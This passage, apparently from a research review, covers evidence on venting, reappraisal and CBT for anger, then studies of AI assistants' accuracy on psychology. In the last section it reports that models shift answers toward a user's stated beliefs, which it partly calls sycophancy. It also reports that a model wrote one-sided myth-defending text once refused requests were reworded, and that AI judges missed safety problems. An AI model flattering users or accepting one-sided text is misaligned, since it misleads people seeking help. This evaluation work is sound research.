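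The most likely reason for the harm from debriefing is that most people recover from trauma on their own, and going over the event again may interfere with that recovery. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (2026) gives this explanation. Even so, Zech and colleagues report that a large majority of people who went through debriefing called it useful.

Trials of car-crash survivors show how much people's sense of being helped can differ from their recovery, even when the problem is serious and researchers follow them for a long time. These trials provide little direct evidence about an argument with a brother.

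### Listeners who offer a new view

Rimé's explanation for why retelling achieves so little is that an emotion depends on how a person interprets an event, so telling the story again with the same interpretation sets off the same emotion. Recovery would therefore require a change in interpretation, which Gross calls reappraisal. A listener could prompt that change or leave the interpretation as it is.

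Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested this with 89 pairs, each made up of a psychology student and someone the student knew well, usually a close friend. The second person watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film that included testimony from girls forced into prostitution, footage of cruelty to animals at livestock markets, and scenes from Nazi concentration camps. The pair then talked about the film for five to ten minutes, with the student as the listener.

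The researchers had assigned each student to be either warm and sympathetic or emotionally neutral, and either to offer a more hopeful view of the film or to give no opinion. The hopeful view included specific points, such as that the footage from the markets had helped to close them and that people are also capable of great kindness.

Right after the talk, friends who had heard the hopeful view rated their upset at 6.2 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for the others. When they watched the film again two days later, the ratings were 5.7 and 7.1, so the gap had widened to about 0.6 standard deviations. Friends of sympathetic listeners felt closer to them and less lonely than friends of neutral listeners, but were more upset right after the talk (7.0 compared with 6.2). All of these differences between the sympathetic and neutral groups had disappeared two days later.

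Nils and Rimé conclude that simply putting an emotion into words made it worse. Their experiment cannot show that, because it compared different listeners and all four groups talked. In two earlier experiments that they cite, people who talked about a film after watching it felt better when they saw it again two days later than people who had only watched it. A 2004 experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues compared talking to a supportive listener, talking to a listener who challenged the speaker's view, talking alone, and not talking. Only the people whose listener challenged them recovered better than those who did not talk.

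Another reason for caution is that the students in Nils and Rimé's experiment had good arguments ready, and their friends had watched a film about strangers. A listener will have a harder time finding an encouraging fact for someone who has just discovered that their partner lied to them.

In the study most like a chat with an assistant, 116 students posted about distressing events on a private forum for three weeks and replied to each other (Nozaki and Mikolajczak, 2023, *Effectiveness of Extrinsic Emotion Regulation Strategies in Text-Based Online Communication*). They wrote 582 posts and 1,823 replies, and rated from 1 to 5 how much each reply they received had eased their feelings. Ratings were 0.14 points higher for each additional sentence of empathy and 0.10 points higher for each additional sentence that offered a new view.

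Those are small effects, and the second depended on how upset the person was. Each sentence offering a new view added 0.18 for milder emotions but almost nothing (0.02) for stronger ones. Practical advice showed the same pattern. The students gave their ratings right after reading a reply, so the study measured the same immediate relief that misled people in Zech and Rimé's experiments, and the benefit of empathy may not last.

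Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023) found a similar result for spoken conversation in *How to Improve Others' Emotions*. They had 121 pairs of strangers talk by video for six minutes about something stressful in one person's life. The more the listener tried to suggest other ways to see the situation, the better the speaker felt. Accepting the speaker's emotions helped only to the extent that the speaker felt cared for and understood. The listeners chose how to respond, so these findings are correlations. Jurkiewicz and colleagues also warn that people can feel offended or demeaned when someone else reinterprets their emotions, particularly if they are anxious or angry.

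### Validating and invalidating replies

Clumsily reframing a person's situation can amount to telling them that they shouldn't feel as they do, and there is some evidence that this increases distress. In a 2011 experiment by Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti, people who received invalidating replies while doing a stressful task became more distressed and more physically aroused than people who received validating ones. Experiments of this kind typically repeat the feedback over about half an hour.

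Brief invalidation may be harmless, and one tactless sentence probably matters much less than a whole conversation of them. In *The who and what of validation* (2022), researchers had participants imagine an emotional scene, then invalidated their feelings for ten seconds. Participants' heart rates fell and their mood improved, possibly because the odd response surprised or interested them.

### Putting a feeling into words

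Another possibility is that naming an emotion weakens it, no matter who is listening. Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022), in *Affect labeling*, showed 63 people upsetting pictures and asked them to choose which of two words better described their feeling. Choosing a word lowered their distress whether they did it while looking at the picture, immediately afterwards or ten seconds later.

Naming the emotion may not be what helps, however. In *Can words heal?* (Constantinou, Van Den Houte and colleagues, 2014), 61 students labelled either the emotion or the content of unpleasant pictures, and both kinds of label reduced what the students felt. The benefit might therefore come from having a small task to do. Either way, choosing one word for a picture is very different from describing a grievance over several paragraphs. An assistant that says "that sounds humiliating" might help a little, but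 these experiments don't show that the help would last.

### What a reply should contain

Telling someone about distress helps beyond the moment only if the reply offers something new to the person, above all another way of seeing what happened. Otherwise people mostly get relief and company, and if they repeat the conversation often enough, they may start dwelling on the problem together (co-rumination). There is less evidence for practical steps, but in the typed replies they helped with milder upsets about as much as a new view did.

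Validation alone does not seem to speed recovery. It is still worth including because people who feel understood may be readier to listen, but it may also weaken the effect of a new view. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, friends who heard the hopeful view from a sympathetic listener rated their upset at 6.1 two days later, compared with 5.3 for those who heard it from a neutral listener and about 7.1 for those who did not hear it. With only about 20 people in each group, the difference between sympathetic and neutral listeners could be due to chance. Nils and Rimé suggest comforting people first and offering the new view later, when they are more open to it. None of these studies tested that order, though it fits the finding that reframing did not help with stronger emotions.

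If a user is hurt that their sister forgot their birthday, an assistant could reply, "It makes sense that you feel hurt. Has she been forgetting other things lately?" This validates the feeling and suggests a different explanation without insisting on it. "What else has she done to you?" sounds just as attentive, but encourages the user to go over the same story again.

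## Trials of reappraisal and of cognitive behavioural therapy for anger

In Nils and Rimé's experiment, a friend supplied the more hopeful view of the film. People can also find another view for themselves, which psychologists call reappraisal. In laboratory experiments, psychologists upset people, tell some of them to reappraise, and ask everyone a few minutes later how they feel. In trials of CBT, they teach reappraisal over several weeks, along with relaxation and other skills, to people whose anger causes them problems. The laboratory instruction is close to the kind of tip an assistant gives, but CBT has better evidence as a treatment for anger.

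### Reappraising one angry thought

Suppose a woman opens the final version of a report she spent a month on and finds that her colleague Dana has left her name off it. She thinks, "Dana did that on purpose, to take the credit." She could reappraise this in several ways:

- She could look for a different explanation: "Dana may have pasted in the names from an early draft, before I joined."
- She could take some distance: "If this had happened to someone in another department, what would I make of it?"
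- She could take a longer view: "By next spring nobody will remember whose names were on the cover, and I'll still be working with Dana."

None of these requires her to think the omission was fine. The different explanation is a guess, which she can check by asking Dana. Even unchecked, it makes her less certain of the accusation that keeps her angry. But it has to be believable. If Dana has left her off two earlier reports, the story about the draft won't convince her, and she would do better with distance or the longer view.

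Experiments have given different results on which form of reappraisal works best. In *Weathering the storm of emotions*, people rated their negative feelings at an average of 4.74 when they just looked at unpleasant pictures, 3.07 when they took a distant view of them and 2.72 when they reinterpreted them. In *Social good reappraisal as a novel and effective emotion regulation strategy*, taking a distant view lowered ratings from 5.89 to 3.65, while looking for a social good in the scene lowered them only from 6.03 to 4.72. These are large drops, but the participants rated pictures both with and without reappraising, so they could guess which ratings the researchers hoped would be lower.

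### How well reappraisal works

The standard estimate comes from *Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012), which pooled 306 experimental comparisons of emotion regulation strategies. Changes in the intended direction count as positive, so a higher number means the strategy worked better.

| Instruction | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| Take another perspective, such as an outside observer's | 0.45 |
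| Reinterpret the event | 0.36 |
| Hide the outward signs of the emotion | 0.32 |
| Think about something else | 0.27 |
| Reinterpret the emotion itself | 0.23 |
| Try not to feel the emotion | −0.04 |
| Try not to think about the event | −0.12 |
| Concentrate on the feeling or the event | −0.26 |

An effect of 0.36 means that about 64% of people who reinterpret an event do better than the average person who does not. That is a useful benefit from a few minutes' thought, but many people would notice no difference. Hiding the emotion ranks surprisingly high partly because the averages include outward behaviour, which is what hiding changes.

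A Penn State textbook chapter on emotion regulation reports the effects of reappraisal by outcome. Strategies that change how a person interprets a situation had an effect of 0.45 on how people said they felt and 0.55 on how they behaved, but no significant effect on bodily measures. This fits the two-factor theory, in which reappraisal changes the label a person gives to arousal but not the arousal itself. The woman may decide that Dana made an honest mistake and still have a pounding heart, which is a reason to combine reappraisal with a way of calming down.

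To estimate the effect to expect in its own study, *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* cites a more recent large-scale study in which reappraisal reduced negative feelings by a similar amount, 0.39.

Most of this research uses upsetting pictures or films, and little of it studies anger. Kanaya and Kawai (2025) searched for experiments on regulating anger by any method and found 76 articles. The findings on anger agree with the wider research. In *Regulating Anger under Stress via Cognitive Reappraisal and Sadness*, researchers made about 180 people angry, then led them to reappraise, to feel sad or to settle into a neutral mood. Among participants who were not also under stress, anger returned to about its starting level only in those who reappraised. The overall statistical test fell just short of significance, so the study gives modest support for reappraisal.

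It is less clear that reappraisal makes people behave better over the years. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Regulation and Aggression*, found that people who habitually use helpful strategies are barely less aggressive than others, and the link was no longer significant after correction for bias. Unhelpful habits were more strongly linked to aggression. Someone with a temper may therefore benefit more from no longer rehearsing grievances than from learning to interpret events more kindly.

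### When reappraisal is the wrong advice

Reappraisal is a poor choice when anger is intense. According to *Emotion regulation strategy usage in a quasi naturalistic context* (2023), laboratory experiments strongly suggest that the stronger the emotion, the more often people choose distraction and the better it works, while reappraisal suits milder emotion. Nozaki and Mikolajczak found the same pattern among forum users, whose stronger emotions barely changed when someone else offered a new view of the situation.

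The usual explanation is that reappraisal takes mental effort, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *The influence of emotion regulation on convergent thinking under different cognitive loads* (2026), reappraisal still did better than hiding the emotion or doing nothing when participants had a demanding mental task. Perhaps a furious person can reappraise but does not want to, because the accusation feels obviously true. Either way, advice such as "try to see it from her side" is better given later, when the person is calmer.

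*Cognitive reappraisal is more effective for regulating emotions* (2025) distinguished emotions, which are about something, from moods, which are not. It found that reappraisal worked better on emotions than on moods, while distraction showed no such difference. Someone who has been irritable all day for no reason they can name has no event to reinterpret, so a walk or an early night might help more.

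Some situations can be changed. If Dana leaves the woman's name off every report, a kinder interpretation may make the woman calmer, but her name will still be missing. Changing the situation, Gross's second point of intervention, is the better option here. She can ask Dana to add the name and agree on a rule for the next report, and her anger can prompt her to do this. An adviser who hears only "how do I stop being angry about it?" may miss the practical solution, which is one reason anger programmes teach assertiveness and problem-solving as well as reappraisal.

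Reappraisal may also be poorly suited to real injustice. Participants in *Lay Theories About Whether Emotion Helps or Hinders* watched part of *Cry Freedom*, a film about apartheid South Africa. They reported very little reappraisal during or after it, and the researchers suspect that the inhumane acts it shows were hard to reappraise. A kinder interpretation of cruelty would usually be false. Acceptance was easier to encourage. Participants led to see emotions as helpful accepted their feelings more than a control group did. When someone has suffered a real wrong, an adviser can, without challenging their judgement of it, ask what they want to do about it or how much more of the week they want it to take up.

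Jurkiewicz and colleagues warn that even a good reappraisal can cause offence if someone else offers it too early. The woman who has just found the report will probably hear "maybe it was an accident" as taking Dana's side.

### Acceptance and distraction

Acceptance is generally a little less effective than reappraisal in the short term. *Effects of Differential Strategies of Emotion Regulation* found that people viewing pictures chosen to cause anxiety or sadness did better with reappraisal than with acceptance or suppression, and it recommends acceptance mainly where reappraisal is not possible. *Sequential effects of reappraisal and rumination on anger during recall* cites similar findings. In Webb and colleagues' table, the closest strategy to acceptance is reinterpreting the emotion itself, for example as a normal reaction, which had an effect of 0.23, compared with 0.36 for reinterpreting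 the event.

Acceptance may work better than a single laboratory attempt suggests, though, because people usually learn it by practice, as in the mindfulness training that O'Dean and colleagues found to reduce anger.

*The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining* directly compared distraction with reappraisal as ways of regulating anger. After a provocation, the 87 participants wrote for a while and then negotiated. Those who reappraised were less angry than those who distracted themselves, both just after the provocation and during the negotiation. Judging by the test statistics, each difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly during the writing or at the end. The reappraisal group also seems to have been slightly less angry before the provocation, which would account for part of the difference.

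The negotiation is interesting because participants had to face a problem again after dealing with their feelings. Distraction doesn't change the grievance, so the anger can return when the person next meets the colleague or opens the email that provoked it. A practical order would be to use distraction or slow breathing while anger is high, reappraise once it has dropped, and accept whatever anger is left. No trial seems to have tested that exact order, but it fits the findings on intensity.

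### What happens in a course of CBT for anger

Most CBT for anger derives from a programme that the American psychologist Raymond Novaco published in 1975. He adapted stress inoculation training, which Donald Meichenbaum had developed for anxiety. The training is named after vaccination because clients face provocation in small doses and practise coping with it. Jerry Deffenbacher, another American psychologist, later tested combinations of relaxation and cognitive techniques, mostly on angry students.

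Beck and Fernandez (1998), in *Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy in the Treatment of Anger*, describe three typical phases: preparation, learning skills and applying them. The number of sessions varies. Saini (2009), in *A Meta-analysis of the Psychological Treatment of Anger*, found an average of 8.5, and a course of eight could go like this:

1. *Triggers.* The therapist explains anger as a chain that runs from trigger to thought, bodily reaction, action and consequence. The client starts a log, and each time they get angry they write down what happened, what they thought, how angry they were and what they did.
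2. *Relaxation.* The client learns to relax one group of muscles after another and practises every day at home, when nothing is wrong.
3. *Quick relaxation.* They learn shorter versions, down to a breath or two, that they can use in a meeting without anyone noticing. They may also learn to take a time-out, which means leaving an argument before it boils over and coming back to it later.
4. *Finding the thoughts.* Client and therapist go through the log for interpretations that recur, such as "they did it on purpose" or "nobody respects me".
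5. *Answering the thoughts.* The therapist asks questions, such as how the client knows it was on purpose, and the client works out other explanations. They also prepare short statements for difficult moments. One of Beck and Fernandez's examples is "Relax, don't take things so personally".
6. *Assertiveness and problem-solving.* The client practises making a complaint or a request plainly, without attacking or giving in, and works out which of their triggers they could remove.
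7. *Rehearsal under provocation.* The client imagines a scene from the log until they feel angry, then uses the skills to bring the anger down. Or the therapist plays the colleague and says something irritating. They begin with mild scenes and move on to worse ones.
8. *Setbacks.* They rehearse the hardest scene, list situations likely to cause trouble in the coming months and plan what to do after a relapse.

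Some therapists begin the rehearsals much earlier and repeat them every week. According to Beck and Fernandez, the aim is for the client to produce the calmer responses automatically and on cue. People with anger problems often know that they should breathe and count to ten but don't do it when someone insults them.

Kjærvik and Bushman found that relaxation alone also reduces anger, so thinking exercises are worth the extra time only if they add some benefit. *Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment of High Anger Drivers* (Deffenbacher, Filetti and colleagues, 2002) offers some evidence that they do. The trial gave angry drivers either relaxation training or relaxation with cognitive therapy. Both reduced anger at the wheel and in general, but only the combination made risky driving less frequent.

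### How much the therapy helps

Beck and Fernandez pooled 50 studies with 1,640 participants. Many were prisoners, violent or neglectful parents, young offenders or aggressive schoolchildren, and others were students with anger problems. The average effect was 0.70, where positive means improvement, so the average person who had CBT did better than 76% of those who did not. Forty-nine of the 50 results were favourable. The pooled studies include Novaco's 1975 study, which had 17 people, no separate control group and an effect of 1.03, and seven trials by Deffenbacher and his colleagues, with effects from 0.45 to 1.43.

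Saini's review is larger and covers only adults. Its 96 studies yielded 139 effects, with an average of 0.76 and a confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.85. It also compares nine types of treatment:

- Programmes that Saini classed as multicomponent, which combine several approaches, had significantly larger effects than CBT, relaxation, stress inoculation or psychoeducation, which mainly gives people information about anger.
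- Cognitive therapy, which works mainly on thoughts, did better than CBT and psychoeducation.
- Psychodynamic therapy had the largest effect on general anger, 1.43, but only two studies had tested it.

The ranking deserves little weight because the studies differ in many ways besides the type of therapy. The "multicomponent" and "CBT" categories also overlap, since ordinary CBT for anger already combines thinking exercises with relaxation. Saini says that nobody had tested whether the categories were valid.

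Relaxation had the largest reported effect on how angry people felt at the moment (0.97), followed by cognitive therapy (0.83). Multicomponent treatment (1.05) and cognitive therapy (0.98) had larger effects than relaxation (0.65) on how readily people became angry in general. So relaxation seems to be better for anger people already feel, and work on thoughts may do more to reduce how often they get angry. Effects on outward expression, such as shouting, were smaller, between 0.18 and 0.61 depending on the treatment.

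The gains seem to last for some months. Studies that followed up after 4 to 16 weeks found an average effect of 0.59. At one year the average was back at 0.76, but all ten of those results came from undergraduates, so they are weak evidence about people with serious anger problems.

DiGiuseppe and Tafrate, who designed a comprehensive treatment model for anger, point out that anger appears to respond less well to treatment than anxiety or depression, for which some reviews report effect sizes above 1.

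Newer meta-analyses cover narrower questions. *A systematic review with meta-analysis of cognitive bias modification interventions for anger* pooled 29 randomised trials, with 2,334 participants, of computer exercises that train people to interpret others as less hostile, which is one ingredient of CBT on its own. The exercises had only small effects on anger. *Comprehensive Review and Meta‐Analysis of Psychological and Pharmacological Treatment* (2025) covers intermittent explosive disorder, a diagnosis for people with repeated impulsive outbursts. It had only three trials for each anger scale, their results disagreed almost completely, and the paper's wording leaves it unclear which group did better, so it gives no reason to change the older estimates in either direction.

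### Reoffending

Reoffending rates can show whether treatment makes anyone safer, which questionnaires about anger cannot. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of CBT Informed Anger Management* (Henwood, Chou and Browne, 2015) examined whether men who took CBT-based anger management courses reoffended. Treatment reduced the risk of reoffending by 23%, and of violent reoffending by 28%. If 40 in every 100 untreated men reoffended, about 31 in every 100 treated men would.

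Men who completed the course did better than these averages, with a 42% lower risk of any reoffending and a 56% lower risk of violence. But Henwood and colleagues compared them with men who had dropped out, and men who can stick to a course for weeks may be less likely to reoffend whatever the course contains. The averages of 23% and 28% are therefore the more cautious estimates.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes for practitioners, gives only the higher figures and describes them as a comparison with men who did not take part in treatment. A reader or AI assistant relying on that page would overstate the course's average reduction in violence by a factor of two.

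### The Karolinska trial

The trial most relevant to someone typing to an AI assistant at home took place in Sweden. In *Targeting Maladaptive Anger With Brief Therapist-Supported Internet-Delivered Emotion Regulation Treatments*, Bjureberg, Ojala, James Gross and colleagues (2022) recruited 234 adults with serious anger problems, 59% of them women, with an average age of 41. Recruitment was unusually easy. In Karolinska Institutet's *Internet treatment for anger works* (2022), Johan Bjureberg says the team had to close the sign-up page within weeks, and suggests that people who are ashamed of their anger like not having to discuss it face to face.

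The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three online courses:

- Awareness (78 people) taught them to notice and name their emotions and to accept them without acting on them. In one exercise, "emotion surfing", they experienced a feeling and let it pass.
- Reappraisal (77 people) taught them to catch their automatic interpretations, spot common errors in thinking and come up with alternatives.
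- The combined course (79 people) taught both.

Each of the three courses had four modules in four weeks and included the same basic CBT: a model of how anger develops, a ranked list of personal triggers, relaxation, time-outs, and a short introduction to communication and problem-solving. The trial therefore shows what awareness and reappraisal add to each other, but cannot show what either does by itself.

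Participants filled in weekly questionnaires for four weeks before the course and throughout it, and 88% responded again three months after it ended. Each cell in the table gives the average score before treatment and three months after it, and lower scores are better.

| Self-reported outcome | Awareness | Reappraisal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward expression of anger | 18.8 → 14.5 | 18.6 → 14.0 | 18.5 → 13.3 |
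| Anger held in | 19.5 → 16.2 | 20.2 → 16.2 | 20.2 → 15.9 |
| General tendency to anger | 23.6 → 18.3 | 23.4 → 17.6 | 23.5 → 17.2 |
| Aggression | 37.4 → 29.3 | 37.5 → 27.9 | 39.9 → 25.4 |
| Rumination about anger | 44.4 → 37.4 | 46.7 → 37.8 | 47.5 → 34.1 |

All three groups improved a lot. The combined course did better than the single ones on outward anger (d = 0.27), aggression (0.43) and rumination (0.41), but not on suppressed anger. These advantages were much larger among people who started with high scores (0.66, 0.90 and 0.80, respectively). Bjureberg and colleagues conclude that the combination suits people with the most severe problems. The results also fit the idea that reappraisal and acceptance work on different things, since someone who can't find a kinder explanation still has a way to let the feeling pass.

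The trial's main weakness is that it had no untreated group. People tend to sign up for a trial when their anger is at its worst, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. The researchers partly made up for this by measuring how scores were already changing in the four weeks before the course. Scores changed faster once treatment began, by 0.91 for outward anger and 0.74 for anger held in. This comparison accounts for the existing trend, but not for participants' hope of improving or their wish to tell the researchers that the course had worked. It also ends with the fourth module, so the improvement at three months has no untreated comparison.

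Eighteen participants reported stress, sadness or irritability from taking part, and three reported relationship problems, though most of these effects were mild. One person felt much sadder after analysing what made them angry, and another was irritated by the reminders to fill in questionnaires about anger.

In *Effects of Online Cognitive Treatment for Problematic Anger*, Howie and Malouff (2014) randomly assigned 75 adults to a brief online cognitive treatment or a waiting list. After four weeks, the treated group reported significantly less anger. The analysis covers only the 59 people who completed the second questionnaire. If people dropped out because the treatment wasn't helping them, leaving them out makes it look better than it was. Even so, this small trial and the larger one without a waiting list both suggest that people can learn these skills online in about a month.

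### Waiting lists and flattering answers

Comparisons with a waiting list tend to exaggerate the effect of a therapy, partly because people who are waiting may put off trying to change. This matters less in trials of therapy for anger. In Saini's review, about a quarter of the studies used waiting lists, many others gave the comparison group an alternative or minimal treatment, and the type of comparison made no significant difference to the results. A lasting tendency to get angry also doesn't fade in half an hour as a single burst of anger does, so natural recovery is less likely to be mistaken for a benefit of the therapy.

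Publication bias is a bigger problem. Saini found an average effect of 0.84 in published studies and 0.54 in unpublished ones, which suggests that trials with disappointing results often go unpublished.

Most trials also rely on clients' own reports. Fifteen of the studies that Beck and Fernandez list used other people's ratings of behaviour instead. A simple average of their effects is 0.63, compared with 0.86 for the 28 that used only self-reports, so most of the benefit remains when someone else does the rating. The comparison is imperfect because those 15 studies measured aggression in children and adolescents, and some raters may have known who had been treated. Still, the result is more encouraging than Kjærvik and Bushman's finding that observers noticed almost no change after training in calming activities.

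*21st Century Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Anger* (2018) covers 42 studies of CBT for anger published since 2000, about 60% of them randomised trials. Forty-one reported a statistically significant improvement. The exception was the only study that measured and corrected for social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

One study can't overturn 41 others, and it may have found no effect for some other reason. But people are often ashamed of anger, and therapy teaches clients how a calm person would answer a questionnaire, so they may report less anger than they feel. A man whose partner or probation officer sent him on the course has a further reason to report that it worked. The reoffending results are the best evidence against this objection, since a clean record is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, though Henwood and colleagues found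 wide differences between studies. About half a standard deviation is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of CBT for anger than 0.70 or 0.76.

### A treatment and a list of tips

Almost everything in the eight sessions fits in a short list: noticing your triggers, breathing slowly, questioning your first interpretation, asking for what you want, and taking a break if you need one. An assistant can produce a good list like this in a few seconds, but the trials tested courses of treatment, and their results don't carry over to a list. Of Saini's nine treatments, psychoeducation is the closest to a list, and it was the only one with less than a moderate effect on general anger. Courses of treatment add four things to the information.

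The first is practice. Participants in the Karolinska trial had weekly homework, including relaxation exercises. They practised the main skills every day and spent about an hour in total practising them on imagined versions of their own triggers. They learned to relax before they needed to, rather than looking up a breathing exercise in the middle of a row.

The order of the skills matters because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Clients can't question an interpretation they haven't noticed, so they keep a log before they start reappraisal. They learn to relax before they rehearse provocations, so that they have a way to calm down when the rehearsal makes them angry, and they rehearse mild provocations before severe ones. A list of eight tips presents all the tips at once, usually with no indication of where to start.

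Feedback corrects mistakes that a person can't see. If someone enters "he was being an idiot" in the log as the trigger, a therapist will point out that this is already an interpretation. Feedback need not take much time. In the Karolinska trial, therapists spent an average of 44 minutes on each participant over the whole course and sent three or four messages. The participants worked through 24,000 to 29,000 words of written material. On average, they opened 3.3 of the four modules and completed 2.7 assignments between modules.

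Dose is the least settled of the four. Effects grew with the number of sessions in Saini's review, but he judged that more than eight added little, and more participants drop out of long courses. *Time on task limits psychotherapy's role in reducing the societal burden* contrasts two programmes that show how much results depend on the clients. In one, outpatients who had volunteered received about 10 hours of treatment over 12 sessions and reported good results. In the other, convicted violent offenders received about 45 hours, which did not reduce violent reoffending. Ten hours might be enough for a man who loses his temper with his children and wants to stop, while 45 may be too few for someone with a long record of violence.

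Nobody has shown how much each of these four adds, and the parts of a course may not work when it is delivered by phone. *Cognitive reappraisal in mHealth interventions to foster mental health in adults*, a 2023 meta-analysis of programmes for mobile devices, found no specific benefit from including reappraisal. It suggests that phone users may be less willing to do challenging mental exercises than people who meet a therapist. Someone who reads "challenge your negative thoughts" on a screen has the right instruction but may never write down a thought and challenge it.

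## Tests of how accurate assistants are about psychology and mental health

An assistant that has the research wrong will give bad advice about anger however kindly it phrases it. Researchers have therefore tested assistants on psychology and mental health in many ways, and they have used "accurate" to mean at least four different things:

- The assistant makes true statements and does not repeat myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains.
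- Its recommendations agree with clinical guidelines.
- When it leads someone through a technique, it covers the steps and does them well.
- Its replies contain nothing harmful and leave out nothing essential, such as asking a frightened person whether they are safe.

An assistant can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Telling a man with a bad temper to "try CBT" is consistent with the trials but teaches him nothing. Advice to punch a cushion repeats a myth, but it would probably pass a test for dangerous content.

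### Fifty myths about psychology

*50 Great Myths of Popular Psychology*, a 2009 book by Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues, explains where 50 common beliefs come from and why research contradicts them. One is "It's better to let out anger than to hold it in". In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four language models to answer "True" or "False" to each of the 50 and then explain the answer. They counted every "True" as belief in a myth.

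When given only the statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash called four of the 50 myths true (8%) and GPT-4o called 12 true (24%). People do much worse, with figures of 63% and 51% in a 2024 study of psychology students, which Koopman and Zuccon use for comparison, and 43% in an older study of 829 people.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because a few of the statements are debatable. For example, "True" is a defensible answer to "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people". The best models get only four statements wrong, so one or two debatable ones make a difference to their scores.

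The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the researchers put "I truly believe" in front of a myth, the models were generally more likely to call it true, and when they put "I'm very sceptical of" in front, they were less likely to. Some of this effect is probably sycophancy, but some of the extra "True" answers could come from an ambiguity in the question. The researchers asked whether "the following statement" was true, and "I truly believe we only use 10% of our brains" is a true statement if the user does believe it.

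Another part of the experiment avoided this problem. Koopman and Zuccon asked a language model to write a short passage arguing that a myth was true, and told it to leave out any reason for doubt. The model complied at first for 42 of the 50 myths, and they reworded the request for the other eight until it complied. They then gave each model the passage along with the question, and did the same with passages arguing that the myth was false. The table gives the share of myths that each model called true.

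| Model | Statement alone | With a passage defending the myth | With a passage refuting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 65% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% | 0% |

Three of the four models changed many of their answers to agree with a one-sided passage. A reader of John Lee's *Facing the Fire* could recreate the experiment by pasting in the page about punching pillows and asking an assistant whether it is right. If someone asks "why is it healthy to let anger out?", the assistant may write a one-sided passage itself. Llama 4 changed fewer of its answers, which suggests that developers can prevent this problem, though the paper does not explain why that model did better.

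Many assistants can also search the web before they answer. To imitate this, Koopman and Zuccon had a simple search program find one web passage for each myth and added it to the question. This technique, called retrieval, generally reduced how often the assistants accepted the myths and made the user's wording matter less. The share of myths Llama 4 accepted fell from 8% to zero. Gemini's share rose from 8% to 10%, a difference of one myth that could easily be chance. How much retrieval helps depends on what the search finds. Koopman and Zuccon expect that scientific papers would correct myths and social media posts would spread them, and a search for "how to let out anger" could find either.

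Koopman and Zuccon report totals for the 50 myths but give no separate result for the statement about anger. That statement could be among the 12 that GPT-4o called true. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and no retest on 2026 models seems to have been published.

Even a correct answer of "False" would be incomplete, because treatments for anger, such as the Karolinska courses, also aim to reduce the anger people hold in. A user who takes "False" as advice to keep quiet has misunderstood the research.

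### Answers marked by professionals

Most researchers ask open questions and have professionals mark the replies. Early results on narrow factual questions looked excellent. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers working for Google, describes a test in which physicians scored answers about postpartum depression. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, averaged 3.93 out of 4 for clinical accuracy. Bard, Google's assistant at the time, scored lower partly because its policy was to advise people to consult a health care provider. Other raters might have rewarded that caution, so an accuracy score depends on what the raters think an assistant should do.

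*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with expert raters. It used 100 questions that people had posted on CounselChat, a public forum where therapists reply, with five questions on each of 20 topics, including anger management. Three language models answered every question, and the researchers added the therapist's reply with the most votes on the forum. They recruited 100 mental health professionals in the US, who did not know that a machine had written any of the answers. Five of them rated each answer, for a total of 2,000 ratings.

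| Average rating | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Online therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Specific to the person (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Contains advice only a professional should give | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

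Llama 3.3 did best on everything except the last row, and GPT-4 and Gemini were middling overall. The therapists did worst on every row, but this is not a comparison with therapy, because they were writing informally on a public forum, before 2022, for strangers they could not question. The results show that professionals can rate a good model's single reply above a popular forum post. The raters' complaints about the models included unconstructive feedback, overgeneralisation and too little attention to the particular person.

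The scores for factual consistency are high, but they record the professionals' own judgement of whether an answer fitted accepted knowledge. Nobody checked each claim against trials. A rater who believes that anger needs an outlet will judge an answer recommending a punching bag to be accurate. Training only partly protects against such errors, since the 2024 myth study found that advanced psychology students believed nearly as many myths as beginners.

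Li and colleagues also had ten professionals write 120 questions designed to provoke the errors seen in the first part. Nine models gave 1,080 answers in total. Each model had its own pattern of mistakes, so a good result for one assistant is weak evidence of how another will do.

The researchers also asked nine language models to rate the answers from the first part. These AI judges overrated the answers and missed safety problems that the professionals had noticed, which is a reason for caution about any benchmark marked by AI, including the two largest from 2026.

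In *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?*, Nguyen, Taher and colleagues tested 22 models on questions based on a US licensing exam for counsellors. The best models passed the minimum standard but did not match experts. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated 1,000 conversations. One of their criteria was helpfulness, defined as the reply's capacity to reduce the user's distress. Experts can only make an informed guess about that from a transcript.

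### Two benchmarks with very different scores

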